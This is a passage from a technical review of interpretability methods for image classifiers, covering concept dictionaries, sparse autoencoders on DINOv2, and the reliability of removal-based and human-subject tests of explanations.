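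In the last inner layer, the score is a weighted sum of activations, so the contribution of concept i is exactly uᵢ(**v**ᵢ·**w**), where **w** contains the weights for the class. With **w** = (1, 0.5, −1), three ways of scoring give the following values for the fox in snow:

| Measure | Ears | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Directional derivative (TCAV) | 2 | −0.5 |
| Occlusion, or gradient times input | 4 | −0.5 |
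| Sobol index (CRAFT) | 0.985 | 0.015 |

TCAV's derivative leaves out the code, so in this layer it would give snow the same value in a photograph with deep snow and in one with none. A Sobol index measures the share of the score's total variation that remains when the program varies one concept and keeps all others fixed. This captures interactions between concepts but loses the sign, so the table doesn't show that snow counted against "fox". It also squares the contributions, which turns a ratio of 8 to 1 into 64 to 1.

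Fel and colleagues proved that, in the last inner layer, occlusion, gradient times input and two related methods give the best possible ranking of concepts for deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add concepts in order of importance. The proof depends on the class score being a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so it doesn't cover earlier layers.

It also concerns the score of the reconstruction, not of the picture. The fox's real activations, (4, 4, 2), give a score of 4 + 2 − 2 = 4, but the two concepts contribute only 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, and the residual contributes the other 0.5. The Naples method avoids this gap by adding the residual back after the decoder, and a concept method could do the same at its own layer, with g(**u**Vᵀ + **r**).

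### From a class to a single picture

TCAV and CRAFT rank concepts for a whole class. Because the scores above depend on the code of a single picture, they also work as local explanations. Fel and colleagues then summarize these local explanations for the class with two numbers. Prevalence is how often a concept is the most important one, and reliability is the classifier's accuracy on the pictures where that concept is the most important.

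For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90 per cent of the pictures. The concept of a pile of round yellow objects was unreliable, with an accuracy of only 40 per cent. The same scores suggested that the network mislabelled an orange as "lemon" because of its peel, and a cathedral roof because of its wedge shape. Unlike a region, each concept also has a record of how well it works on other pictures.

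### Sparse autoencoders

Standard programs for k-means, PCA and NMF need all the activations at once, which is impractical with hundreds of millions of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns from one batch at a time. Its encoder, usually a single layer, computes the code from the activations, and its decoder is the dictionary. In the TopK version, the encoder keeps the K largest entries of the code and sets the rest to 0. With K = 2, the values (3.1, 0.2, 1.4, −0.5) become (3.1, 0, 1.4, 0). The vanilla version penalises large codes, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which an entry becomes 0.

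These dictionaries usually have more atoms than the layer has neurons. The reasoning is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few features are active at a time.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on network activations for the 1.28 million pictures in ImageNet. One of the networks was DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from pictures without labels. It isn't a classifier, but researchers often add a simple one on top. Each pass through the data gave more than 250 million tokens (a token is the list of activations for one patch), and training took 50 passes. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations better than two versions of NMF that accept negative activations.

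### Two runs, two dictionaries

The same paper found a serious weakness, which is that the dictionary can change when an autoencoder is retrained on the same data. Fel and colleagues trained each autoencoder four times, changing only the random starting numbers. They paired the atoms of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, then averaged the pairs' cosines (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Higher is better here, unlike in the 2023 table. For TopK on DINOv2, the average was 0.54. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a cosine of only 0.58 with its closest match in another.

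Fel and colleagues suggest that, as a first approximation, half the concepts return in a new run and the rest are new. The average cosine alone isn't enough to establish this, because two pairs with cosines of 1.00 and 0.08 have the same average as two pairs with 0.54 each. In the first case, a user could keep the concepts that return and ignore the others, while in the second, every concept would have changed. In both cases, two researchers could explain the same picture with the same method and list different concepts.

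### Atoms made from real activations

Their remedy comes from archetypal analysis, a method that Cutler and Breiman published in 1994, in which each atom must be a weighted average of real data points. If the data points are the activations (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give the atom (3, 1). The atom (−1, 3) is impossible because no weighted average of these points gives it.

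Weights for 250 million tokens would take too much computation, so the program first summarises the tokens by 32,000 k-means centres and averages those. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, also lets each atom move slightly away from its average. The results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts were:

| Method | Variation rebuilt (R², %) | Stability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.925 | 0.999 |
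| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Vanilla autoencoder | 83.9 | 0.710 | 0.838 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5 | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 89.9 | 0.539 | 0.560 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3 | 0.927 | 0.973 |

RA-SAE reconstructs the activations as accurately as TopK and is about as stable as the older methods, but its dictionary contains at least one pair of near-duplicate atoms. Its coherence, the similarity of the two most similar atoms in the dictionary, is 0.973 (last column). The three most stable methods also have the three highest coherence values. If many atoms resemble each other, a second run is more likely to contain a close match for each, so some of the stability may come from similarity between atoms.

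The starting point may also contribute. In the published outline of the code, each atom begins at one of the k-means centres. If the runs used the same centres, they also began with the same dictionary, an advantage TopK did not have. Starting a TopK autoencoder from those centres would show how much the constraint itself adds.

Fel and colleagues added two tests of whether the atoms are meaningful. One compares the dictionary with a classifier's weights for each class and averages the similarity of the best-matching atoms. For the network ConvNeXt, TopK scored 0.17 with both 512 and 32,000 atoms, while one setting of RA-SAE scored 0.12 with 512 atoms and 0.56 with 32,000. A high score shows that the dictionary contains directions that matter to the classifier. But an atom that matches the weights for "rabbit" represents the whole animal, so for a mid-level explanation it is closer to a prototype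 than to a part.

The other test uses collages of four objects, such as gems, from a known set of 9 to 20. The dictionary has one atom per object, and the test measures how well the best atom for each object indicates whether it is present. On DINOv2, TopK scored 0.81 and RA-SAE 0.94. TopK's score is less impressive than it seems, because an atom that never fires is right whenever the object is absent. If the four objects in a collage always differ, that is 56 per cent of the time with 9 objects and 80 per cent with 20.

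### What the concepts in DINOv2 respond to

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used an archetypal dictionary of 32,000 atoms to study DINOv2 in more detail. With only 8 atoms per token, the dictionary accounts for more than 88 per cent of the variation. This is very sparse for a single token, but a picture has 261 tokens, so it could use up to 2,088 different atoms.

Fel and colleagues measured a concept's importance for a task by multiplying its average activation by its match with the task's weights. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, the three most important concepts regularly included one that was active everywhere except on the animal. This concept disappeared when they masked the animal, so it didn't simply represent background. They call such concepts "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as "the object exists, but not here".

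Heat maps of concepts can therefore mislead. A user who saw the snow highlighted around a fox would conclude that the network relied on the snow, although the activity depended on the fox. The map shows where a concept is active, but finding out what activates it requires changing the picture.

Some concepts can't be shown on a heat map. DINOv2 has four extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. Hundreds of concepts were active only in the registers, and those the researchers inspected responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. A dictionary learned from activations can therefore include some features that segmentation can't find, because no region of the image isolates them.

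The network used different concepts for other tasks. The 50 most important concepts for outlining objects all followed edges and contours. To study depth estimation, the researchers removed particular cues from pictures and found three main groups of concepts, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture.

The study also raises doubts about treating each concept as an independent direction. Some pairs of atoms pointed in nearly opposite directions and represented opposites, such as white and black shirts. Three atoms were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image. Fel and colleagues hypothesise that a token combines several mixtures, for instance one that places it near "rabbit" among animals and another near "brown" among colours. A concept would then be a bounded region around typical examples, and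 a list of directions would describe it only roughly.

### Comparing concepts with human labels

Many dictionaries rebuild the activations about equally well, so researchers need another way to choose between them. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares the atoms with the directions that a concept bottleneck model learns. This kind of model first predicts human-labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from them.

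The comparison uses the cone of a dictionary, which is the set of vectors its atoms can produce with nonnegative weights. The cone of (1, 0) and (1, 1) contains their sum, (2, 1), but not (0, 1), which would require subtracting the first atom. If a dictionary has learned a human concept, that concept's direction should be in or near the cone, and a few atoms should be enough to produce it. Coverage is the share of the human directions' squared length that the dictionary can rebuild in this way.

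Rocchi and colleagues checked their measures on an autoencoder with random, untrained atoms, and the results show that a single measure can make a worthless dictionary look good. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, the trained dictionary had a coverage of 0.01 and the untrained one 0.87. Random atoms point in all directions, so their cone is wide and most things are near it. The trained dictionary did better on other measures, as expected. Its codes predicted 77 per cent of the variation in the human concepts, against 27 per cent for the random codes. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, this gap was much smaller, at 86 against 77 per cent.

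None of the dictionaries agreed closely with the human labels. The six kinds of autoencoder tested on CUB scored between 0.05 and 0.13 on a measure that compares the 20 most active concepts in each picture, where 1 means perfect agreement. The archetypal version was narrowly the best on two of the three networks, but the vanilla and JumpReLU versions had higher coverage on all three. A dictionary can apparently be stable without being much closer to the concepts people use. Low agreement doesn't prove that the atoms are wrong, because the labels include only what someone chose to label.

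### When only one dictionary fits

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, ask when the data determine a single set of concepts. They call a model identifiable if any two versions of it that produce the same activations must contain the same concepts, apart from harmless differences such as order or scale.

Suppose every activation is an exact weighted sum of at most s atoms. By a classic result, the dictionary is then unique, up to order and scale, if every set of 2s atoms is linearly independent, meaning that no atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others. To see why the condition uses 2s, suppose two different codes with at most s atoms each gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2s atoms that adds up to zero, which independence rules out. Proving that the atoms are also unique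 takes a longer argument.

The dictionary with atoms (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and their sum, (1, 1, 1, 1), meets the condition for s = 1 but not for s = 2. The picture (5, 5, 5, 5) has only the code (0, 0, 5) if one atom can be active, but it also has the code (5, 5, 0) if two can be active.

The usual sparse autoencoder limits the number of active atoms but doesn't require them to be linearly independent, so it has no such guarantee. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the dictionary after training. For the DINOv2 dictionary, with 8 active atoms per token, every set of 16 atoms would have to be linearly independent. There are about 6 × 10⁵⁸ such sets, too many to test one by one. Two atoms in exactly opposite directions would be enough to break the condition, and the opposite pairs in DINOv2 come close to this. However, the theorem allows negative weights. If weights had to be nonnegative,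 white and black shirts could remain separate concepts even if their atoms were opposite.

The result also depends on strong assumptions. It requires unlimited data, an exact fit, and codes in which any combination of s concepts can occur. Real dictionaries leave more than a tenth of the variation in the residual, and some combinations, such as a fox's ear on a car, hardly ever occur. Squires and Ravikumar list inexact fit as an open problem. Even if only one dictionary fits best, training may stop at a worse one, so two runs can still produce different dictionaries. Uniqueness would make explanations repeatable, but it wouldn't show that people can recognise the concepts or that the network uses them.

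### What carries back to regions and image dictionaries

An image dictionary is the special case where the layer is the picture itself, so the uniqueness result applies directly. With only 25 atoms for 784 pixels, the Naples dictionaries should easily satisfy the independence condition. The problems are that the atoms don't rebuild the pictures exactly and handwritten digits contain only some of the possible combinations of strokes.

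The same stability test applies here. A researcher can learn the clothing dictionary twice from different starting points, pair up the atoms and average the cosine similarities of the pairs. If the sleeve atom doesn't reappear in the second dictionary, an explanation that depends on it deserves less trust.

The archetypal constraint doesn't carry over as well to dictionaries learned from images, because an average of whole pictures is usually a blurred whole picture. Every drawing of the swimmer contains a torso and four limbs, so no average of the drawings shows a single limb. The constraint suits DINOv2 because its tokens describe small patches, some of which show little more than an ear. An image dictionary could use it only by learning from patches. The result about the best way to score concepts doesn't transfer to pixels either, because the classifier's output isn't a weighted sum of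 pixels.

Regions have no shared dictionary, so the question of uniqueness doesn't apply to them, but they can help check concepts. If a concept is active in the snow around a fox, an experimenter can remove the snow and the fox in turn and see which removal stops the concept from being active.

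## Testing whether the features drove the decision

If an explanation gives a fox's head the highest relevance for "fox", removing the head should lower the "fox" score more than removing a less relevant part. An experimenter can check this by removing features one after another and recording the classifier's output. The result depends on the removal method and on how much of the image disappears at each step.

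### The removal test

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the test in the form that the Naples group later used:

1. Rank the features from most to least relevant.
2. Replace the most relevant one with random noise and record the class score.
3. Replace the next one too, leaving the earlier noise in place, and continue down the list.

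The recorded scores form the MoRF curve, short for "most relevant first". A steep fall means that the ranking found features the score depends on. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) turns the curve into one number:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) Σₖ [f(**x**⁽⁰⁾) − f(**x**⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L.

Here L is the number of removals, f is the class score, **x**⁽⁰⁾ is the original picture and **x**⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after k removals. Researchers then average the result over many pictures.

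Suppose a photograph has three regions, a fox's head, its tail and the snow, and a method ranks them in that order. Removing them one at a time in that order lowers the classifier's score from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and then 0.1. The drops from the original score are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the AOPC is their average, 1.8 / 4 = 0.45. Removing the regions in the opposite order gives scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and an AOPC of 1.2 / 4 = 0.30.

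Even the worst order gets 0.30, because every order ends with the same noise-covered picture. The method's result should therefore be compared with what a random order would get. If the score is 0.7 without the tail and 0.4 without the head and the snow, the six possible orders average 0.375. The method's ranking is only 0.075 better than chance.

Samek and colleagues used this baseline when they tested heat maps on 5,040 pictures from each of three collections. They replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels in each picture, 15.7 per cent of its area, and repeated the procedure ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Gradient-based heat maps did worse than a random order on one of them.

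The test can also start with the least relevant feature, in which case a good ranking keeps the score high for longer. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality...* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) runs the test both ways and subtracts the average score when the most relevant feature goes first from the average when the least relevant goes first. For the fox, this gives 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. A random ranking averages 0, so this measure needs no separate baseline.

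*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) describes two closely related tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from most to least relevant and measures the area under the curve; a lower area is better. Insertion starts from a blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order; a higher area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

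### Removing atoms and latent variables

In their 2020 paper on computing relevance, Apicella and colleagues adapted the test to mid-level features by treating each feature as one region and replacing all its pixels with random values. They plotted AOPC relative to a random order. Their method did better than LIME on photographs and better than Explanation Maximization on facial expressions.

This adaptation works well for regions but less well for atoms, which can overlap. If two atoms overlap, noise over the first also destroys part of the second, leaving less of the second to remove later. The noise also destroys the residual in the pixels it covers, so the atom's measured effect includes the effect of any evidence in that part of the residual.

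We can instead subtract the atom's contribution from the picture, which leaves the residual in place but can produce impossible pixel values. For example, subtracting the atom (1, 1, 0, 0) eight times from the picture (9, 7, 0, 2) gives (1, −1, 0, 2), where the second pixel has negative brightness.

Apicella and colleagues (2022) tested latent variables by adding noise to the code in order of relevance and decoding the result. Their method got an AOPC of 0.595. They warn against comparing this with the results for regions, because changing one latent variable can alter the whole picture. The paper lists the number with the STL-10 results, but labels the curves in its figure as coming from the Aberdeen faces.

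### The 2022 results

For regions, the 2022 paper reports the following average AOPC values for VGG16:

| Method | 100 STL-10 photographs | 50 Aberdeen faces |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Single partition with LRP | 0.598 | 0.571 |
| Hierarchy with LRP | 0.732 | 0.661 |

LIME's values are very low. Suppose a picture has ten regions, and its score falls from 0.9 to 0 once noise covers everything. The full drop of 0.9 at the last step alone adds 0.9 / 11 = 0.08 to the AOPC, whatever order the regions are covered in. An AOPC of 0.042 would require at least 21 regions and a score that stayed almost unchanged until the last one was covered. Alternatively, the test may have stopped before noise covered the whole picture. In both cases, covering the regions that LIME ranked highest hardly affected the classifier's score.

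Other experiments make the Naples result surprising. When Knab and colleagues removed at most three regions chosen by LIME, between 33% and 72% of the labels changed, depending on the segmentation. Pihlgren and Främling found that LIME did about as well as its competitors if it had enough altered copies to learn from. On their two-way measure, it scored 6.8% with 50 random copies, 24.1% with 400 and 25.8% with 4,000 or more. A method that just averages the drops in score got 16.0%, 22.9% and 25.6% with the same numbers of copies. With 49 regions and a constant, LIME has to estimate 50 numbers, so 50 copies are too few to average out errors. Too few copies could explain part of the Naples result, but LIME scored well above chance even with 50.

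The 2022 paper plots a curve for a random order but doesn't give its value, so readers can't tell from the table whether LIME did better than chance. If it did clearly worse than chance, the cause is more likely to be a fault in the experiment than a weakness of LIME. The paper's conclusion calls the group's results "comparable" to LIME's, although the hierarchy scored 17 times as high on the photographs and 47 times as high on the faces.

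Differences in region size may explain part of the gap between the hierarchy and the single partition, but they can't explain the gap between LIME and the hierarchy, because those two used the same regions, from the finest level. The first drop in the AOPC formula is always 0, which lowers the average more when there are few steps. If the score falls from 1 to 0 at the first removal, the AOPC is 5/6 = 0.83 with five regions and 50/51 = 0.98 with fifty. But if the test stops after a fixed number of steps, larger regions have the advantage because each step removes more of the picture.

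The hierarchy also changes the order of removal, because the program removes all the small regions inside one large region before it moves to the next. In the earlier example of four pixels with relevances (0.5, −0.4, 0.1, 0.2), the last two form the large region with the higher total, so the program removes the fourth pixel, then the third, the first and the second. A plain ranking would start with the first pixel. The hierarchical order removes neighbouring parts together, and a connected hole may affect a classifier more than scattered holes of the same total size.

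The results for faces are also hard to interpret because the classifier has only two labels, so even a face covered in noise gets one of them. If the classifier always labelled noise "male", only the scores of faces originally labelled "female" would fall. With equal numbers of each, the average drop could hardly exceed 0.5. The hierarchy's average drop was 0.661, so probably either the sample was uneven or the classifier treated partly covered faces differently from fully covered ones. Separate results for the two labels would help to show which.

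A few controls would settle most of these questions:

- the AOPC of a random order, given as a number
- a random order that also finishes one large region before starting the next
- LIME's scores, sorted by the same hierarchical rule
- the single partition and the hierarchy tested on the same small regions
- LIME with increasing numbers of altered copies.

If the random hierarchical order came close to 0.732, the hierarchy's high score would be due to the order of removal rather than the relevance scores.

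### Pictures the classifier has never seen

A photograph with patches of random noise is unlike anything in the classifier's training set. Suppose noise over plain snow lowers the "fox" score from 0.9 to 0.6 because the network mistakes the speckles for gravel. The test will then count the snow as relevant, even though the classifier didn't use it to classify the original photograph.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of the test's "most fatal flaws". Its experiments with VGG16 included removing pixels at random, and it concludes that the score falls both because information is lost and because the picture looks unnatural.

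Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject removal tests altogether. They argue that nobody knows how to remove a concept completely without affecting others, and that a network behaves unpredictably on unrealistic inputs. In one experiment they cite, researchers hid a model's reliance on undesirable features by changing only its behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Tests that set a concept's weight to zero in an inner layer have the same problem, because they may create activations the network would never otherwise produce.

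A steep curve can also come from a few pixels that happen to fool the network. In a test described in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the curve for Integrated Gradients dropped by far the fastest at first but then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, small changes that cause large errors. Using regions should reduce this risk, since the program can't pick out isolated pixels.

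One response is to replace the noise with something less disruptive, such as a plain colour, a blurred copy or a patch painted in to match the surroundings, but each has its own problems. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each region with its own average colour hides less from the classifier than using one colour for every region, especially when the regions are small. A small patch of orange fur has almost the same colour throughout, so its average is still orange.

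*Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, average-coloured and blurred fill-ins. This makes the result less dependent on any one fill-in, but the average can hide differences between them. If a method beats its rival with black fill-ins but loses with blurred ones, the reader should see both results.

Erasing a concept's pixels may not remove the concept, even if the fill-in is perfect. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* reports that networks may infer it from its surroundings. For example, a network might represent antlers when an image shows a deer's body in a forest with the antlers erased. If the "deer" score stays high, the antlers' pixels weren't necessary, but the network may still have used the concept.

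### Retraining and filling in from neighbouring pixels

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests a classifier on altered pictures like those it was trained on. The experimenter removes the pixels rated most relevant from every training picture, trains a new network of the same design on the results and measures its accuracy. If the removed pixels carried the important information, the new network's accuracy should be low.

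*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) left ROAR out of its experiments because ROAR takes a lot of computation and can't test individual explanations. ROAR also tests a retrained network instead of the one we want to explain. If the original classifier recognised foxes by their ears, a network retrained with the ears removed can learn to use their tails. Accuracy will then stay high even though the explanation of the original was correct.

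The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. If the Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines a fox and the area is filled with grey, a fox-shaped hole remains, and a retrained network could learn to recognise it. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports that the work introducing ROAD ("remove and debias") demonstrated this kind of leak and replaced retraining with a better way to fill the gaps.

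ROAD estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. For example, if a row has the values 3, ?, ?, 9 and each missing pixel must equal the average of its two neighbours, the missing values are 5 and 7. This method blurs the edge of the hole and requires no new network. *H-Sets* (2026) chose ROAD over ROAR because ROAR takes more computation, and over insertion and deletion because they create artefacts. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes running ROAD in both orders, starting from the most relevant pixel and from the least relevant.

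ROAD works better on scattered pixels than on large regions. If only a few pixels are missing, their neighbours give a good idea of what was there. But when a whole ear is missing, ROAD can only spread the surrounding colours across the gap, which leaves a smooth patch that may still look unnatural.

A program can also generate a complete new input without the feature, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* does for video. The paper compares the effect of removing the chosen features with the effect of removing the same number at random. But in a photograph, a program filling the space where a fox's ear was might draw another ear.

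### Tests with a known answer

Removal tests are hard to judge because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. An experimenter can solve this by adding a known cause to the data. For example, they could add a small white square to every fox picture in the training set, train a classifier, and then add the square to pictures of cats. If the classifier labels the cats "fox", the square is the cause, and a good explanation should rank the region containing it first. If a dictionary has no atom for the square, the residual should receive most of the relevance.

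*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) tests methods that change a picture until its predicted label changes, using a dataset that deliberately includes a misleading feature. This feature covers more pixels than the real one and varies less in position, which makes it easier for a network to learn. Its larger size also makes it possible to check whether a method is biased towards small features.

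*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, 2026) introduces two collections of artificial picture pairs. The two pictures in each pair differ in exactly one attribute. If the autoencoder has a feature for that attribute, that feature should change in the expected direction while the others stay much the same. This tests what a feature represents. To test whether a classifier uses the feature, the experimenter would also have to compare the class scores of the two pictures.

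Planted causes are usually simple, so a method that finds a white square may still miss a subtle texture. Tomsett and colleagues tried to generate pictures with known explanations, but they had to use very simple models, and the results didn't carry over to more complex ones. A test with a planted cause can therefore show that a method fails on an easy case, but passing it is weaker evidence that the method works on harder ones.

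Researchers can also check a measure of explanation quality on a case where the best explanation is known. For a network's last layer, this is the layer's own weights. Kumar and Ahuja started with these weights, then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally replaced the concepts as well. A sound measure should give each version a worse score than the one before.

Two earlier measures failed. The measure from the concept method ICE doesn't use the importance scores, so it still gave a perfect result when they were random. A measure from another method, ConceptSHAP, matched only 9 per cent of labels when given the correct explanation, but 98 per cent when given a completely random one.

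### Do the tests agree?

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heat map that can outscore leading methods on existing measures.

Tomsett and colleagues examined the disagreement more closely in a network that classifies small photographs. They compared AOPC, in both orders, with a measure that removes one pixel at a time and correlates each drop in the score with the pixel's relevance. They also compared filling in the removed pixels with the average colour and with random colours. They concluded that the measures weren't capturing the same property, and that details of the calculation could significantly change the results.

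Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranked the methods in the same order for every picture. They found that the measures can be statistically unreliable when applied to single heat maps. An average over 100 pictures may therefore show which method is better overall but be of little help in deciding which explanation to trust for a particular picture.

The scores also depend on how researchers deal with unnatural pictures. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), the method RISE had a deletion score of 0.411 on ResNet50, but 0.256 with a version of the test that corrects for such pictures. We can't compare deletion scores from two papers without checking that both used the same version.

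Deletion and insertion tests can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. In the earlier example, either of a fox's ears is enough for the label. Deleting one ear leaves the score unchanged, which shows that a single ear isn't necessary, but inserting one into a blurred picture raises the score to its maximum, which shows that it is sufficient.

Disagreement between fill-ins is harder to justify, because changing the fill-in isn't meant to change what the test measures. Pihlgren and Främling consider the difference between the two orders more reliable than either order alone, citing earlier work in which rankings from a single order changed with the fill-in. Subtracting one run's scores from the other's cancels noise that lowers all scores equally, but not noise that happens to resemble another class.

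None of these tests measures how much an explanation helps people. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), deletion, insertion and a related measure were all poor predictors of practical usefulness.

### What recent benchmarks show

When the features are image regions, benchmarks suggest that the segmentation and the number of samples matter more than the relevance formula. Pihlgren and Främling evaluated more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring on 1,000 pictures and three networks. With at least 4,000 random copies, LIME, Shapley values and two averaging methods all scored between 24.0 and 25.8. A paper that compares two complete methods may therefore credit the formula with an improvement that comes from the regions.

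Methods that use a hierarchy of regions remain competitive on newer networks. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* compared its own method with seven others using ROAD, treating lower scores as better. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, its method scored 0.190 and beat all seven. On a similar network, DeiT-B/16, it scored 0.215 and narrowly lost to ShapBPT, which calculates Shapley values over a hierarchy of regions and scored 0.208.

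Recent papers on concept-based methods usually report that their own method performs best. *ConEx* (2026), which combines segmentation with concepts from a vision-language model, reports consistently better results than ACE, ICE and a method called MCD across five networks. *FACE* reports higher scores than ICE and CRAFT. Its results for ICE also show that the choice of test matters a lot. Switching the network from ResNet-34 to MobileNetV2 barely changed ICE's insertion score, from 0.908 to 0.916, but lowered its deletion score from 0.484 to 0.346. *FACE* treats a higher deletion score as better, contrary to the usual convention.

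*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows why tests of concepts also need a random baseline. The model predicts classes through concepts. Keeping only the three most important concepts for each picture preserved an accuracy of 79.16 per cent, while keeping three random ones preserved 54.91 per cent. Without this comparison, the first figure would look like stronger evidence than it is. The baseline was demanding because the random concepts were drawn only from those that supported the prediction.

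Kumar and Ahuja compared seven concept methods with the same measure, SURF. For each class, SURF multiplies each of a picture's concepts by the importance that the method gives it, and adds the results to predict the classifier's score. It converts the predicted scores into probabilities, and the error is half the sum of the absolute differences between these and the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives "fox" 0.80, "dog" 0.15 and "cat" 0.05, and the explanation predicts 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the error is (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.20.

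With five concepts per class on a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into about a hundred categories, the results included:

| Method | Probability error | Labels matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2 |
| HU-MCD (concepts from SAM regions) | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Most of them find the right label but get the other classes badly wrong. Kumar and Ahuja also point out that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD reconstruct the scores partly from residuals that no user could interpret, so even these three methods' results in the table reflect information that the displayed explanation leaves out.

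This conclusion is somewhat too harsh for local explanations. ICE and CRAFT learn separate concepts for each class, and an explanation of "fox" doesn't need to predict the score for "piano". The errors do matter for contrastive explanations, since "why fox and not dog?" depends on both scores. SURF also uses a method's importance scores as weights in a sum, which doesn't suit CRAFT's Sobol indices because they have no sign. It applies only to a network's last layer.

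SURF and a removal test gave different results in one case. The paper that introduced HU-MCD claimed that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD, based on removing concepts from pictures. Using SURF, Kumar and Ahuja found this only when both methods used few concepts. With more concepts, MCD was more faithful.

### A protocol for mid-level features

1. **Use the same regions for every method.** Fix the segmentation before scoring anything, and repeat the comparison with a second segmentation. To compare ways of scoring atoms, use one dictionary.
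2. **Match the area.** Plot the class score against the share of the picture removed instead of the number of regions, and compare methods at the same share, such as 10 per cent. For this test, rank regions by relevance per pixel. Otherwise a large sky can go before a small beak and use up most of the area.
3. **Include a random baseline.** Shuffle the same regions at least ten times, and report the average and the spread. If a method removes regions in a hierarchical order, the random baseline should too.
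4. **Use several fill-ins and both orders.** Noise, a plain colour and an estimate from neighbouring pixels are a reasonable minimum. Report each result separately. If the winner changes with the fill-in, the test hasn't settled which method is better.
5. **Report the residual's share.** For a dictionary, subtract all the atoms and record the score that remains. With the linear classifier (0.5, 0.5, 2), the picture (4, 2, 1) and the code (2, 0.5) from the earlier example, this leaves (0, 0, 0.5) and a score of 1 out of 5, which matches the 20 per cent that relevance propagation gives the residual. In a real network the two shares can differ, and a large difference means that the relevance scores are a poor guide to what happens when the atoms are removed.

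## Testing whether people understand the model better

Removal tests don't involve people, so an explanation can do well on them even if nobody recognises its features. Experiments with people usually test whether participants can recognise a feature, whether they agree on its name, or whether an explanation helps them predict what the classifier will do. Success on one of these tests doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, participants may all recognise a fox's ear and call it an ear, but still be unable to predict which photographs the classifier will mislabel.

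The Naples group inspected features itself to judge whether they were understandable, and its papers from 2020 to 2022 report no user studies. In the 2022 paper, Apicella and colleagues call parts "intuitively more humanly interpretable" than pixels, and also criticise other explanation methods for relying on researchers' intuition. Other groups have tested explanations with participants, mostly using concepts learned from a network's activations.

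### Spotting the intruder

In an intruder test, participants see several examples of one feature and one example of something else, and have to find the odd one out. This should be easy if the feature's examples have something visible in common.

Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked them to pick the image that didn't belong with the others. Fifteen of the sets were based on concepts found by ACE, and fifteen on concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants chose correctly in 99 per cent of the ACE sets and 97 per cent of the hand-labelled sets, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

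*CRAFT* (2022), which introduced the method of the same name, tested whether people could find the intruder among five image crops. The intruder came from another concept of the same class, which made the test harder: a rabbit's paw is harder to pick out among rabbits' ears than a car is. The 36 machine-learning experts got 70 per cent right and the 37 lay participants 61 per cent, against 20 per cent for guessing. When CRAFT split concepts into narrower ones, the scores rose to 75 and 67 per cent, although only the lay participants' improvement was statistically significant. The ACE and CRAFT tests differed too much to show which method finds clearer concepts.

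Correctly picking the intruder doesn't show what the participant recognised. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* describes a study with 72 users. In one example from it, the intruder is the only bird in the set and also the only animal with a black coat, so two people could choose it for different reasons and form different ideas of the concept.

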